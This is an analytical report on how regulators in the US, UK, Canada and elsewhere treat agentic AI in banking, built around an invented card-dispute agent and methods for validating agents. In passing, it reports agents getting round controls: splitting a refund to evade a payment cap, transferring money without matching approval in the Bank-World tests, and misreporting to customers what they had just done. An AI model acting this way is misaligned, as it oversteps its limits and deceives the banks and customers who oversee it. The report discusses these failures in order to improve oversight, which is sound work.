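If the invented bank uses three tiers, the agent as it stands belongs in the top one because it sends letters that affect legal rights, that the bank cannot take back, and that no employee reads first. The refunds alone would not put it there, because $500 a case is modest and the bank can stop the payments. A risk manager who gave more weight to the refund cap might reasonably choose the middle tier, but that would put the bank's losses ahead of the customer's.

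The bank could bring the agent down a tier by letting it pay claims on its own but sending every proposed refusal to a clerk. If the agent proposed refusing 30% of disputes, clerks would read 600 letters a day. At three minutes each, that is 30 hours of work, or about four people. The agent could still pay fraudsters, up to the cap, but it could not turn away an honest customer without a clerk's agreement.

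The OCC's criteria are a better scale than materiality under SR 26-2 because they also include what the agent can access and whom it can harm. Under SR 26-2, a large bank could rate the dispute agent immaterial.

A weakness of these tiers is that if human oversight lowers the tier, a bank can lower it by adding a person who approves everything. The OCC's definition of human on the loop guards against this a little. In Morrison Foerster's summary, it calls for both authority and the "practical ability to intervene". One employee who watched all 2,000 cases during an eight-hour shift would have about 14 seconds for each. That employee could stop the agent if something looked very wrong, but could hardly correct individual refunds.

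### Model risk management returns as a suggestion

In April the OCC excluded agents from its model risk guidance, but in November it listed model risk management among the subjects that examiners may consider when they look at agents. The two texts do not formally conflict. In a footnote to the November framework, the OCC repeats that the April principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. In the framework's fifth component, "Model Risk Management Extensions", it adds, in Morrison Foerster's paraphrase, that some of the principles "may be instructive" for developing, using, validating, governing and monitoring other kinds of AI.

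A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work. Morrison Foerster lists the considerations as the consequences of the use, its rate of change, its non-determinism (the same input can lead to different results) and its reliance on outside or continuously updated models. The dispute agent's wrong refusals and frequent changes are reasons to check it more often than a credit scorecard, but the vendor's secrecy limits how much of it anyone at the bank can check. It is less clear why any of these considerations would justify a less independent reviewer, since an agent that can give different answers to the same case makes it easier for its builder to show only the good ones.

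In practice, the component helps banks that already want to validate their agents justify doing so. Such a bank can run the dispute agent through an adapted version of its usual cycle and tell an examiner that the OCC considers the cycle relevant. A bank that prefers not to can reply that the OCC does not expect it to, and the framework also supports that answer.

The treatment of risk appetite is similarly loose. A bank's risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk its board is willing to accept, and boards usually express it as limits, such as a ceiling on credit losses. The OCC states that banks need not define a separate appetite for AI and that examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category. An AI error should count as operational, compliance or credit risk, depending on what it damages. Yet Morrison Foerster report that, under governance and accountability, a board and senior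 managers "may establish" a separate appetite for AI.

A board that has set no appetite for AI risk should expect examiners to ask about it, even if setting one is not required. The board can answer through its existing risk categories, and a specific limit is more useful than a general statement that the bank has a low appetite for AI risk. For the dispute agent, the board might decide under compliance risk that no more than one refusal in 200 may be wrong. If the agent refuses 600 claims a day, the limit allows three wrong refusals a day, and staff would have to re-examine a sample of refusals to check whether the agent stays within it.

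In its spring survey, the OCC supported banks' "measured approach" to generative and agentic AI. According to *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a client note from the law firm Goodwin, the OCC was describing banks that keep human oversight in their workflows and use AI mostly for productivity and customer experience. The dispute agent is used in customer service, but its workflow has no human oversight below $500. It goes further than the practice the OCC supported, though the OCC has not told banks to stay within that practice.

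The OCC calls the framework "a living document" and plans to update it regularly. It also discloses that its staff prepared the text with the help of AI, and that a human in the loop then reviewed, edited and approved it.

### State examiners

The framework is the OCC's alone, so it does not formally apply to examinations of state-chartered banks. On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors had already announced a resource to help state examiners assess the use and risks of AI (release carried by Targeted News Service). The resource covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms, including many mortgage lenders and money transmitters.

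Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their examiners have a guide to inspecting AI that contains questions, documents and risk tiers. National banks hold most bank assets, so the guide matters most to the many small institutions that SR 26-2 excludes because of their size.

*State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, points out that the state guide also covers generative systems that federal model risk guidance does not. In November, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reported that states were making AI oversight part of routine supervision and setting expectations for how banks document their use of AI. The OCC, by contrast, states that its framework sets no expectations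 for banks. Tandem's *What Are the Regulators Saying About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a software vendor's summary, notes that the council through which federal and state supervisors coordinate their examinations has run several training sessions on AI for examiners.

A bank's charter therefore strongly affects which questions examiners ask. If the invented bank is a national bank, its examiner may work from the OCC's sixteen components. If it has a state charter and $5 billion in assets, both the size threshold and footnote 3 put its agent outside SR 26-2, but a state examiner may still have a list of documents to request. The small bank could face more specific questions about its agent than a much larger state-chartered bank in a state whose examiners do not use the guide. The customer with the disputed hotel charge has the same legal rights in every case.

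### Does the exclusion leave a gap?

Some critics think the agencies left too much to the banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes this complaint, and notes that bankers must work out how to handle agentic AI in particular for themselves. It also cites a figure from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave large gaps in cover. The increase is less informative than it looks, because there were very few such suits in 2021, when hardly anyone used generative AI, and the count is not limited to banks. The point about insurance is more useful, because a bank may be wrong to assume that its policies would pay for an agent's mistakes. Pape reports that state attorneys general have taken the complaint to Congress and want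 it to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

Others argue that the gap is small. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* attributes the exclusion to the pace of the technology and argues that existing expectations about risk still apply, as do the other rules on what banks do with AI outputs. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, grants that federal guidance stopped short of rules for AI but thinks examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

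The agencies' case rests on the novelty and rapid change they cite in the footnote and on a general preference for lighter supervision. In its April news release, the OCC (2026) said it wanted to "reduce unnecessary burden" and concentrate examinations on real risks. Experience with SR 11-7, which the agencies left in force for fifteen years, supports their case. Davis Polk describes the 2011 text as widely seen as too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. If the agencies had written a chapter on generative AI in 2023, it would probably have covered chatbots that invent facts and included little on software that moves money, and banks might have spent years on paperwork about the wrong problem.

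However, the technology's newness only partly justifies what SR 26-2 leaves out. Rapid change is a good reason to omit detailed validation methods, which might be obsolete within a year. But the OCC produced its own framework less than seven months after joining the other agencies in calling the technology too new, and much of that framework does not depend on how the technology develops. A bank should know what its agent may do, who is accountable for it and how to switch it off, whichever model it runs on. SR 26-2 could have covered those points in a paragraph.

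Harker and the American Banker article are right that banks still have legal duties covering agents despite footnote 3, but the dispute agent shows a weakness in their argument. Most of these duties take effect after something has gone wrong, or require an examiner to show that serious harm is likely. A badly tested agent that costs a bank $15,000 a day and wrongly turns away a few customers will rarely meet the financial test, so an examiner who spots it early can do little more than recommend a fix. The examiner could not have enforced SR 11-7 either, but could have pointed to its description of sound practice, which banks took seriously. The closest equivalent for agents is now a document that the OCC tells banks they are not expected to use.

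## Do other countries' rules reach agents?

Examiners in the UK and Canada do have a description of sound practice that they can apply to the dispute agent, because supervisors there define a model broadly enough to include a system that writes letters and sends payments, and neither country has excluded agents. Singapore has proposed guidelines that cover agents by name. The EU's AI law reserves its heaviest duties for particular uses of AI, which do not include settling card disputes.

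### The United Kingdom

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks' safety and soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how they treat customers. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which bankers call SS1/23, took effect on 17 May 2024.

The PRA kept most of the 2011 American definition, so the method itself still has to be quantitative. But the model's output does not have to be a quantitative estimate, because the PRA says output can be "quantitative or qualitative".

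This settles most of the argument over whether the dispute agent is a model. Its language model computes probabilities, which makes the method quantitative, and a refusal letter is qualitative output. A bank that wants to exclude the agent has one argument left, which is that the background to SS1/23 describes model outputs as "estimates, forecasts, predictions, or projections", and a $180 payment is none of these. The argument is weak, because the PRA tells banks to set the scope of their frameworks by the formal definition. Still, the passage suggests that in 2023 the PRA had in mind systems that inform a decision-maker, much as US regulators did.

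The PRA also addresses rule-based methods, such as the ten lines of refund code that could pay out as much as the agent. It says a bank should consider applying the relevant parts of its model risk framework to those that are complex and have a material bearing on business decisions. Simpler ones still need "sound and clearly documented management controls". That is a modest demand, but under SR 26-2 the bank decides what such code needs.

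SS1/23 applies to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, and only if the PRA has allowed them to calculate capital requirements with their own models. A smaller British bank that uses the regulator's standard formulas is not covered, and neither is the London branch of a foreign bank, though the PRA invites both to use the principles. This test has the same weakness as the $30 billion threshold in the United States, because a bank can rent an agent whether or not it has permission to model its own mortgage losses.

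For the banks it covers, SS1/23 carries more weight than SR 26-2. It sets out expectations, not rules, but the PRA expects banks to assess themselves against it at least once a year and give their boards the findings and a plan to fix any gaps. Banks must also make a named senior manager responsible for model risk, and British regulators can take action against that manager personally.

### What British authorities say about agents

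The British authorities have mostly said that existing rules apply. Jessica Rusu of the FCA said in December 2025 that the regulator would use the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to put customers' interests first (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). The month before, the banks' trade body, UK Finance (2025), had argued against adding regulation prematurely.

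On 1 April 2026, two deputy governors of the Bank of England, Breeden and Woods (2026), wrote to ministers that SS1/23 was technology-neutral and that they intended to build on it during the year. They also said they were keeping under review whether AI needed further guardrails, because the technology was advancing so fast. On 17 April, the American agencies gave the same reason, the speed of AI's progress, for leaving agents out of their guidance.

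In May, officials at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that keeping someone accountable overall matters more than putting a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). For the invented bank, this would mean making a manager accountable for every refusal letter, whether or not a clerk reads it first. That manager would probably still want clerks to read some of the letters.

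In July the FCA published the Mills Review of AI in retail finance, which makes seven priority recommendations, according to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026). Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), interprets the review's main message as being that AI is changing from a back-office tool into a more autonomous part of how firms deliver regulated services. In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Days later, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported a warning from the Bank's Financial Policy Committee that agents at different institutions could amplify market volatility if they respond to similar information. A bank could not find this risk by checking only its own agent.

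### Canada

Canada's federal supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has widened its definition of a model, while American agencies have narrowed theirs. OSFI's earlier guideline on model risk covered only models that generate quantitative estimates, according to a note by DWW. OSFI published the wider definition in September 2025, seven months before the American change, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027.

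OSFI's *Guideline E-23* defines a model as anything that uses assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI and machine learning, to turn input data into "results". The assumptions can come from theory, evidence or judgement. The dispute agent's letters and refunds are results, so the agent is a model. The only requirement that is awkward to apply is that a model present its outputs in a form useful to business lines and control functions, because the agent sends its output to customers and the payment system. A readable daily log would probably meet this requirement.

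Institutions asked OSFI to narrow the definition. Munipalle, the OSFI director who signed the letter published with the guideline, replied that OSFI had left it "intentionally broad". The guideline applies to every federally regulated bank, insurer and trust company, including foreign branches, in proportion to its size and complexity.

This definition is wide enough to cover a spellchecker that ranks corrections by probability. OSFI deals with such cases through the risk rating. A bank has to identify the spellchecker and record six basic facts about it, such as its owner, its developer and its rating. If the rating is negligible, the bank can exempt the tool from the other requirements, provided it has a robust process for approving and tracking exemptions. Munipalle's letter shows that institutions had asked about this kind of tool, such as ChatGPT used to summarise documents.

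For the dispute agent, the rating would matter more than the definition. OSFI's factors include the model's autonomy, effect on customers, regulatory risk, portfolio size, and possible operational or financial damage. The agent acts alone and sends letters that affect legal rights, so it would be hard to rate it low. Its rating under the PRA's scale is less certain. The scale's materiality measures include the number of customers affected, but the others concern the model's importance to business decisions, solvency and financial performance. The scale treats unstructured data and poor explainability as signs of complexity, so a British bank could rate the agent as highly complex but not very material.

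### What the bank would have to do

The invented bank would have these duties for its agent if it were British and used its own capital models, or if it were Canadian after 1 May 2027.

| Subject | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for it | an owner for the agent and a named senior manager for all model risk | an owner for the agent; senior management assigns the roles |
| Before launch | independent review of inputs, calculations and outputs, then approval | independent review of soundness and performance, then approval |
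| The vendor's foundation model | satisfy itself that the model meets the bank's own validation standards, and validate its own use of it | validate and monitor it in proportion to its risk, and obtain adequate documents |
| Changes | after a material change, compare results before and after with what actually happened | review after changes to algorithms, parameters or supporting components |
| In use | monitor at a frequency that depends on the tier; restrict use if performance falls badly | monitor against set thresholds; have a plan for failure |

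American banks don't have to do any of this for an agent, but most of it would help. The review before launch alone might have caught the problem with undated screenshots, because a reviewer testing a few hundred invented disputes would very likely include some with poor evidence.

The duty to review changes is harder to carry out. If the bank rewrites the agent's instructions twice a month, and the refund policy, the agent's tools and the vendor's model each change four times a year, that makes 36 changes a year. If the bank reviewed every change and each review took one validator two weeks, this agent alone would need 72 weeks of work a year. The real figure would be lower, because OSFI lets banks scale reviews to the model's risk and set their own criteria for what counts as a material change. However, the agent's high risk rating calls for more review, which would limit the reduction.

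OSFI refused institutions' request for a grace period to validate vendors' updates after they had gone live, though Munipalle notes that a bank may have an exceptions policy for limited and specific uses. The bank would need a contract that lets it stay on the old version until its validators have tested the new one. Otherwise it would have to send 2,000 disputes a day back to clerks. OSFI also made no allowance for vendors that will not share documentation.

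### The second rulebook in Canada

OSFI addressed agents specifically in a July 2026 bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the bulletin's suggestions come from OSFI's guidelines on technology, operational resilience and outside suppliers, and it refers to E-23 only briefly, for model risk.

OSFI suggests several measures for controlling agents. A bank can give each agent its own identity, so that the agent's actions are not recorded under an employee's name. It can grant the agent only the permissions it needs, through credentials that expire quickly, and keep a list of the tools the agent may use. It can require a person to approve high-impact actions, and it can test what happens when the system fails. OSFI says only that institutions "can consider" these measures, so they are softer than the expectations in E-23.

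OSFI's bulletin also advises banks to treat what AI generates as an input to a decision, not as the final outcome. This advice does not fit the dispute agent, whose output is the refund itself. The bank could follow it only by putting a clerk or a rule between the agent and the payment system. Canada has the widest definition of the three countries, but its supervisor still turned to other guidelines to control what an agent can do.

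### Singapore, Hong Kong and the EU

The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The proposal covers AI in general, including generative AI and agents, at all financial institutions, so its scope does not depend on what counts as a model. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. Firms would have twelve months to comply after the Authority issued the final text. Such guidelines do not have the force of law, but how well a firm follows them can affect the Authority's assessment of it. The new guidelines would add to the Authority's older principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in AI.

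Hong Kong's banking supervisor published a paper on agentic AI in 2026. In *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, Lai (2026) reports that the industry welcomed the paper as supportive, but that smaller banks could find its model governance difficult.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by use. It treats systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, human oversight and monitoring after launch. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

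Deciding whether a hotel owes someone $180 is not an assessment of creditworthiness, so the dispute agent would not be subject to the high-risk duties. If the bank also let the agent raise a customer's credit limit as an apology, the agent would probably be assessing creditworthiness and could become high-risk, even if its underlying software stayed the same. In either case, the AI Act generally requires that people know when they are dealing with a machine, and EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Whether refusing a $180 claim has a significant enough effect is debatable.

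The EU's banking authorities have concentrated on conventional uses of AI rather than agents. In November 2025, the European Banking Authority compared the AI Act with banking law for credit scoring and found no significant contradictions. In July 2025, the European Central Bank added machine learning to its guide to the internal models that calculate capital.

EU securities law has a closer precedent. Investment firms must test trading algorithms before deployment, apply limits before each order goes out, monitor trading in real time and keep records, as Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. These duties apply because the software can place orders, whether or not it estimates anything. A similar rule for payments would cover both the dispute agent and the ten lines of refund code, without anyone having to decide whether either is a model.

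### Does a wider definition solve the problem?

A wider definition makes it clear that the agent needs an owner, a reviewer and an entry in the bank's records. That is useful, and the American agencies could have adopted such a definition. But SS1/23 and E-23 then call for work that validators learned to do on credit and pricing models.

The PRA, for example, expects documentation detailed enough for an outside expert to understand how a model works and replicate its results. If the dispute agent had a 98% chance of repeating each of its 20 steps when rerun on the same case, it would repeat the whole case only 67% of the time (0.98^20). The bank could still replicate the agent's overall refusal rate, which may be more useful. For vendors' models, the PRA asks only for enough detail to validate the bank's own use.

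Ren and colleagues, who study agents that trade securities, argue that these agents break three assumptions behind financial oversight. The assumptions are that the logic of a decision is written down, that the system's only state is the firm's own books, and that a validated version behaves the same way until someone deliberately replaces it. Agents give explanations that may not match why they acted, keep their own memories, and can change when a vendor updates the model. The dispute agent breaks the first and third assumptions, but it breaks the second only if it keeps notes between cases.

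Bankers have told the Bank of England much the same. At three roundtables it held with regulated firms in late 2025, several participants thought the traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable as generative and agentic systems spread (Bank of England, 2026). They found the emphasis on a model's inner workings untenable for complex AI, and several wanted to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems do. Yet participants also praised SS1/23 as pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, though firms have an interest in broad principles that they can interpret for themselves. The two views are compatible if SS1/23 is flexible enough to allow a different kind of validation, but nobody has really tested whether it is.

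Some evidence suggests that British banks were struggling with model risk management before agents became common. In October 2025, the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) brought together heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies. The firms' early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in how they classified, recorded, monitored and validated models, and they were still working towards full compliance with SS1/23 almost 17 months after it took effect. Oliver Wyman sells advice on such problems, but the supervisor was finding similar ones.

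The PRA met chief risk officers from 21 firms the same month. Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe banks whose policies rated every AI model as at least medium in complexity but whose inventories listed some as low. A bank can easily defeat a wide definition this way, by accepting that a system is a model and then giving it a rating that brings little scrutiny.

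The PRA also warned that checking a model every six months may be too slow if the model can recalibrate itself. The dispute agent does not recalibrate itself, but a vendor's update could have the same effect. If an update came the day after a check, the agent would handle about 365,000 disputes before the next one. The PRA suggested fallback models and, in extreme cases, kill switches. It also criticized a standard validation tool, methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, because they assume that the inputs are unrelated. If income and rent rise together, such a method may attribute the effect to the wrong one. These were problems with conventional machine learning, and the slides do not mention agents.

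The survey behind the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank ran with the FCA, suggests that firms are coping partly by limiting their agents' autonomy. It found that 80% of respondents had deployed agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. If these figures are right, British supervisors have seen very few systems like the dispute agent and have rarely had to apply SS1/23 to them.

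The survey's figures on vendors are more worrying. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, a figure Wraight (2026) also reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the vendors' assurances. A bank in that position would have trouble showing that a vendor's model met the bank's own validation standards, as SS1/23 expects. The survey is limited evidence about banks because only about 100 firms completed it, they reported on themselves, and SS1/23 does not cover many of the firms the two regulators supervise.

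Canadian institutions have not yet had to comply with E-23, so the evidence from Canada is their comments on the draft. They told OSFI that validating hundreds of models would be onerous and that some vendors' products were black boxes. OSFI first proposed giving them twelve months to prepare. They asked for three years and got a little under twenty months. OSFI conceded little on substance. On generative AI, Munipalle replied that the guideline's principles do not vary with the type of algorithm.

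Classing every agent as a model would also miss harm that arises between agents. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), written in a personal capacity by researchers at Santander's AI laboratory, proves this with a lending example. Two applicants both deserve a score of 640, and the cut-off is 600. A cautious system deducts 20 points from one and 60 from the other, whose short credit history makes the estimate less certain. The first gets the loan with 620 and the second is refused with 580. A check that people with equal adjusted scores receive equal treatment finds nothing wrong, and every system in the bank could pass it while the bank as a whole turned away creditworthy people with short histories. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often. The PRA asks banks to map how their models depend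 on one another, which would help a validator notice that several agents make the same deduction, but someone would still have to count the refusals across those agents.

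## Can an agent be validated the way a model is?

Validators who learned their work on credit scorecards now have to decide whether a bank can rely on a dispute agent. A scorecard returns the same probability of default whenever the applicant's details are the same. The agent issues refunds and letters after about 20 steps, and two runs on the same case can end differently. In *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance*, a comment for Risk.net, a US model risk leader writes that the discipline has relied for more than two decades on models giving a stable, repeatable output for given inputs. Conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring all depend on that assumption, and an agent creates a different problem for each.

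### Conceptual soundness

To judge a scorecard's design, a validator goes through its inputs one at a time. Past arrears, for example, should raise the estimated risk. If they lower it, the developers have probably made a mistake in the data or included two inputs that measure nearly the same thing. The validator also checks that the borrowers in the sample resemble the people who will apply, since a scorecard built on mortgage customers may mislead the bank about students. Some validators then build a rival model on the same data to see whether the two models rank applicants similarly.

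A validator can do almost none of this for the dispute agent's foundation model. No single parameter represents an undated screenshot, and the vendor does not disclose the training data. The agent will give reasons for a refund if asked, but Ren and colleagues cite tests on financial classification tasks in which models' stated reasons did not match what drove their answers.

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that, for the models the guidance covers, benchmarking against other models may be more practical than examining a model's theory. A bank could similarly compare foundation models on public tests. According to *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), which draws on experience of validating generative AI in financial institutions, a bank should not approve a system on that evidence alone. Fixed benchmarks are poor at revealing failures in fetching documents,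 using tools or passing cases to a person, and those failures depend on what the bank builds around the model.

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, measured how much that surrounding program, often called a harness, matters. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, built a simulated retail bank with a 40-section manual that paraphrases EU rules on matters such as consumer credit and payments. Four models, all small enough for a bank to run on its own computers, each handled 156 cases in five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 episodes. One harness gave the model the whole manual, another required it to search for the relevant section, and a third used a second copy of the model to review every action before it took effect.

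The harness made little difference on average, with accuracy across the four models ranging from 87.3% to 92.1% depending on the harness. But one model scored 93.6% with the reviewer and 82.1% when it had to search for the policy, dropping from first to last of the four. Another scored about the same in every harness. The test for whether the harness effect differs between models fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07), so the pattern needs confirmation. Even so, a bank that had validated the first model with the reviewer and then switched to the search tool would have been relying on a result that overstated the model's accuracy.

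Most of the design that a validator can examine is therefore the bank's own, including the agent's instructions, the policy documents, the tools, the refund cap and the order in which the agent receives information. Somebody at the bank chose each of these and should be able to explain why.

Huyut's results suggest starting with rules that involve counting days, which caused trouble in every harness. The agents often cancelled a loan after the 14-day window had closed, and adding the reviewer left the score on those cases at 66.7%, probably because the reviewer made the same mistake. The dispute agent faces a similar rule, because Regulation Z requires a cardholder's written notice to reach the bank within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. Huyut tested models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, and stronger models may count days without difficulty. But a few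 lines of ordinary code would get the date right every time, and a validator can read them in a minute, so letting a language model do the counting is a design fault even if it usually succeeds.

A bank can also redesign the agent to make it easier to examine. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends validating separately what an agent believes about its situation, what it forecasts and how it acts, because an agent with badly calibrated beliefs can still get good results for a while. The bank could require the dispute agent to record a probability of fraud before each decision. Validators could then check that probability as they check a scorecard's, and see whether the agent refuses claims when it is high. This would restore only some of the old separation between an estimate and a cut-off, because the agent might write down one probability and act on something else. The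 probability itself may also be unreliable, since Ren and colleagues report that every model in one set of forecasting tests was overconfident.

### Outcomes analysis without an answer key

A bank can check a scorecard's predictions against actual defaults within a year or two. If 1,000 borrowers each had a predicted default probability of 3%, about 30 should default, and if 60 do, the bank knows that defaults were about twice the predicted number. The dispute agent makes no such prediction, and the bank may never learn whether its decision was right. In the hotel dispute, the bank could try to recover the $180 from the hotel through the card network, and the hotel's reply might show that it never accepted the cancellation. The bank may not do this for small sums, and complaints are a poor substitute because they mostly reveal wrong refusals.

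Other disputes have no single right answer even when all the facts are known. For example, the bank's policy requires written evidence, but two experienced clerks may disagree about whether an undated screenshot counts. Drug developers have the same difficulty with agents that help run clinical trials. *VITAL* (2026), a validation framework for that industry, recommends structured judgement by subject experts where no gold standard exists.

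The invented bank could do this with its clerks. Suppose two clerks separately decide the same 500 old disputes and agree on 440 of them, or 88%. If the agent agrees with each clerk about as often as they agree with each other, it is performing like a third clerk. A target of 99% agreement would make no sense, since the clerks don't reach it. Many of the 60 cases on which they differ will reveal gaps in the policy that the bank can close before the agent has to decide similar cases.

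Clerks are slow to grade results, so developers often have a second language model do it. According to Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026), an article for risk managers, the second model may share the failings of the first. The second model therefore needs its own validation file, including a comparison of its grades with those of expert reviewers and a record of changes.

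### The right result by an unapproved route

Suppose the invented bank owes a customer $700. The refund tool rejects any payment above $500, so the agent sends $350 twice. The refund would pass outcomes analysis, because the customer received exactly what the bank owed, and each payment would pass a check on its size. But the agent has bypassed the limit that was meant to bring in a person, and it can do the same when the bank owes nothing.

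Outcomes analysis misses this because it covers only the final result. That is usually enough for a scorecard, since its intermediate calculations don't directly affect customers. An agent's intermediate steps are themselves actions, subject to the bank's limits and much of consumer law. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, an opinion piece in American Banker, adds that a vulnerability an agent creates through such steps can be hard to spot and can compound while the agent keeps working.

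Agents do take such routes in tests. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models from autumn 2026 on tasks at two simulated banks, including loan payoffs and supplier payments. On nine tasks that needed approval for a payment, agents moved money in 255 attempts. In 31 of these they had no approval at that point, and in 10 more they paid a different amount from the one approved. In one attempt, an agent read that its request to transfer $51,800 was still pending, with only $43,650 approved, and transferred the $51,800 anyway. In another attempt at the same task, the same model waited for approval before making the same transfer, so the final balances would not distinguish the two attempts. One of the four models never moved money without matching approval.

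*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether an agent left each case in the right state and whether it followed the rules on the way. Seven models attempted 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated sectors, with another language model playing the customer. The paper's opening example is a disputed bank transaction. If a customer reports an error by phone and the bank wants written confirmation, Regulation E requires the bank to say so at the time and give the address for sending it. An agent that skips this notice can still file the same dispute as one that gives it.

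The seven models made 140 attempts at the banking tasks. The case ended in the right state in 132 attempts (94.29%), but the agent also followed every rule in only 8 (5.71%). Across all six sectors, the case ended in the right state in 69.29% of attempts, and the agent also followed every rule in 13.81%.

These figures probably exaggerate the harm to customers. An attempt failed if the agent broke even a minor rule, and the researchers had added some rules of their own to the legal ones. A language model also judged many of the breaches. An expert who re-examined 120 attempts agreed with about 95% of the failures the judge had found, but the expert was a software engineer rather than a lawyer, and the team had used the same attempts to refine the judge. Even if half the recorded failures were harmless, a validator who looked only at the final state would still have badly misjudged these agents.

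The remedy is trajectory review, in which validators check the agent's steps as well as the result. They should read the log of executed tool calls, because the agent's messages can misreport what it did. Huyut found 287 episodes in which the agent broke a rule, and in 26% of them it told the customer that it had not done what it had just done. Typically, it processed a late loan cancellation, and when the customer pleaded for an exception, it replied that the deadline had passed and it could not help. Anyone reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The customer's plea was scripted and may have invited the denial, so the exact share is uncertain, but quality teams that sample only conversations will miss some of the worst errors.

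Nobody can read 2,000 logs a day, but code can answer many of the questions about them, such as whether the agent looked for an earlier refund before it paid and whether its payments on one dispute added up to more than $500. Checking whether a letter gave the true reason for a refusal is harder and needs a clerk or a second model.

### Repeated runs

An agent's answers vary, so validators learn little from one test run. Informa Connect's article advises them to run the system many times on a fixed set of cases and report the distribution of results. It gives the example of a system with a mean score of 0.88 for faithfulness to its sources, a standard deviation of 0.04 across 20 runs, and a threshold of 0.85. The mean passes, but if the scores follow a bell curve, about 23% of runs fall below the threshold, which a report of the mean alone would not show. The article also recommends reporting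 the worst cases, because the average can still be good when one report in 20 leaves out a required name.

A stricter measure, pass^k, was introduced with the 2024 benchmark τ-bench and is the share of tasks that an agent completes on every one of k attempts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts that GPT-4o completed 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all of eight attempts. Models have improved greatly since then, but the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time remains. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results from 20 attempts by each model at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time. Claude Opus 5 was the most consistent, completing 48% every time.

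Consistency does not guarantee quality. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times across three finance tasks. Small models were nearly perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate, while the strongest models repeated their decisions between 50% and 96% of the time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score the consistency of an agent that succeeds at a task with probability p as (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. They therefore use consistency as one of twelve measures. They leave safety out of the overall average, because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would still score well. Across 15 models released over two years, they found that accuracy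 had improved much faster than reliability.

The main 2026 tests on banking and customer-service work vary widely in difficulty. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes one of the hardest, in which the agent has to search about 700 policy documents to find the bank's rules.

| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huyut | 156 short retail banking cases, 4 models, 5 harnesses | 87% to 92% correct, depending on the harness |
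| Yu and colleagues | 120 customer-service tasks in 6 sectors, 7 models | right result 69%; right result with every rule followed 14% |
| Rupawalla | 50 banking tasks, 4 models, 8 attempts at each | 34% to 55% fully correct on one-message tasks; 37% to 44% on longer conversations |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | 507 business tasks, 20 attempts at each | best model completed 48% of tasks every time |
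| *Learning on the Job* | 97 bank customer-service tasks with hidden rules | best published results about 25% on one attempt, and about 40% with the right documents supplied |

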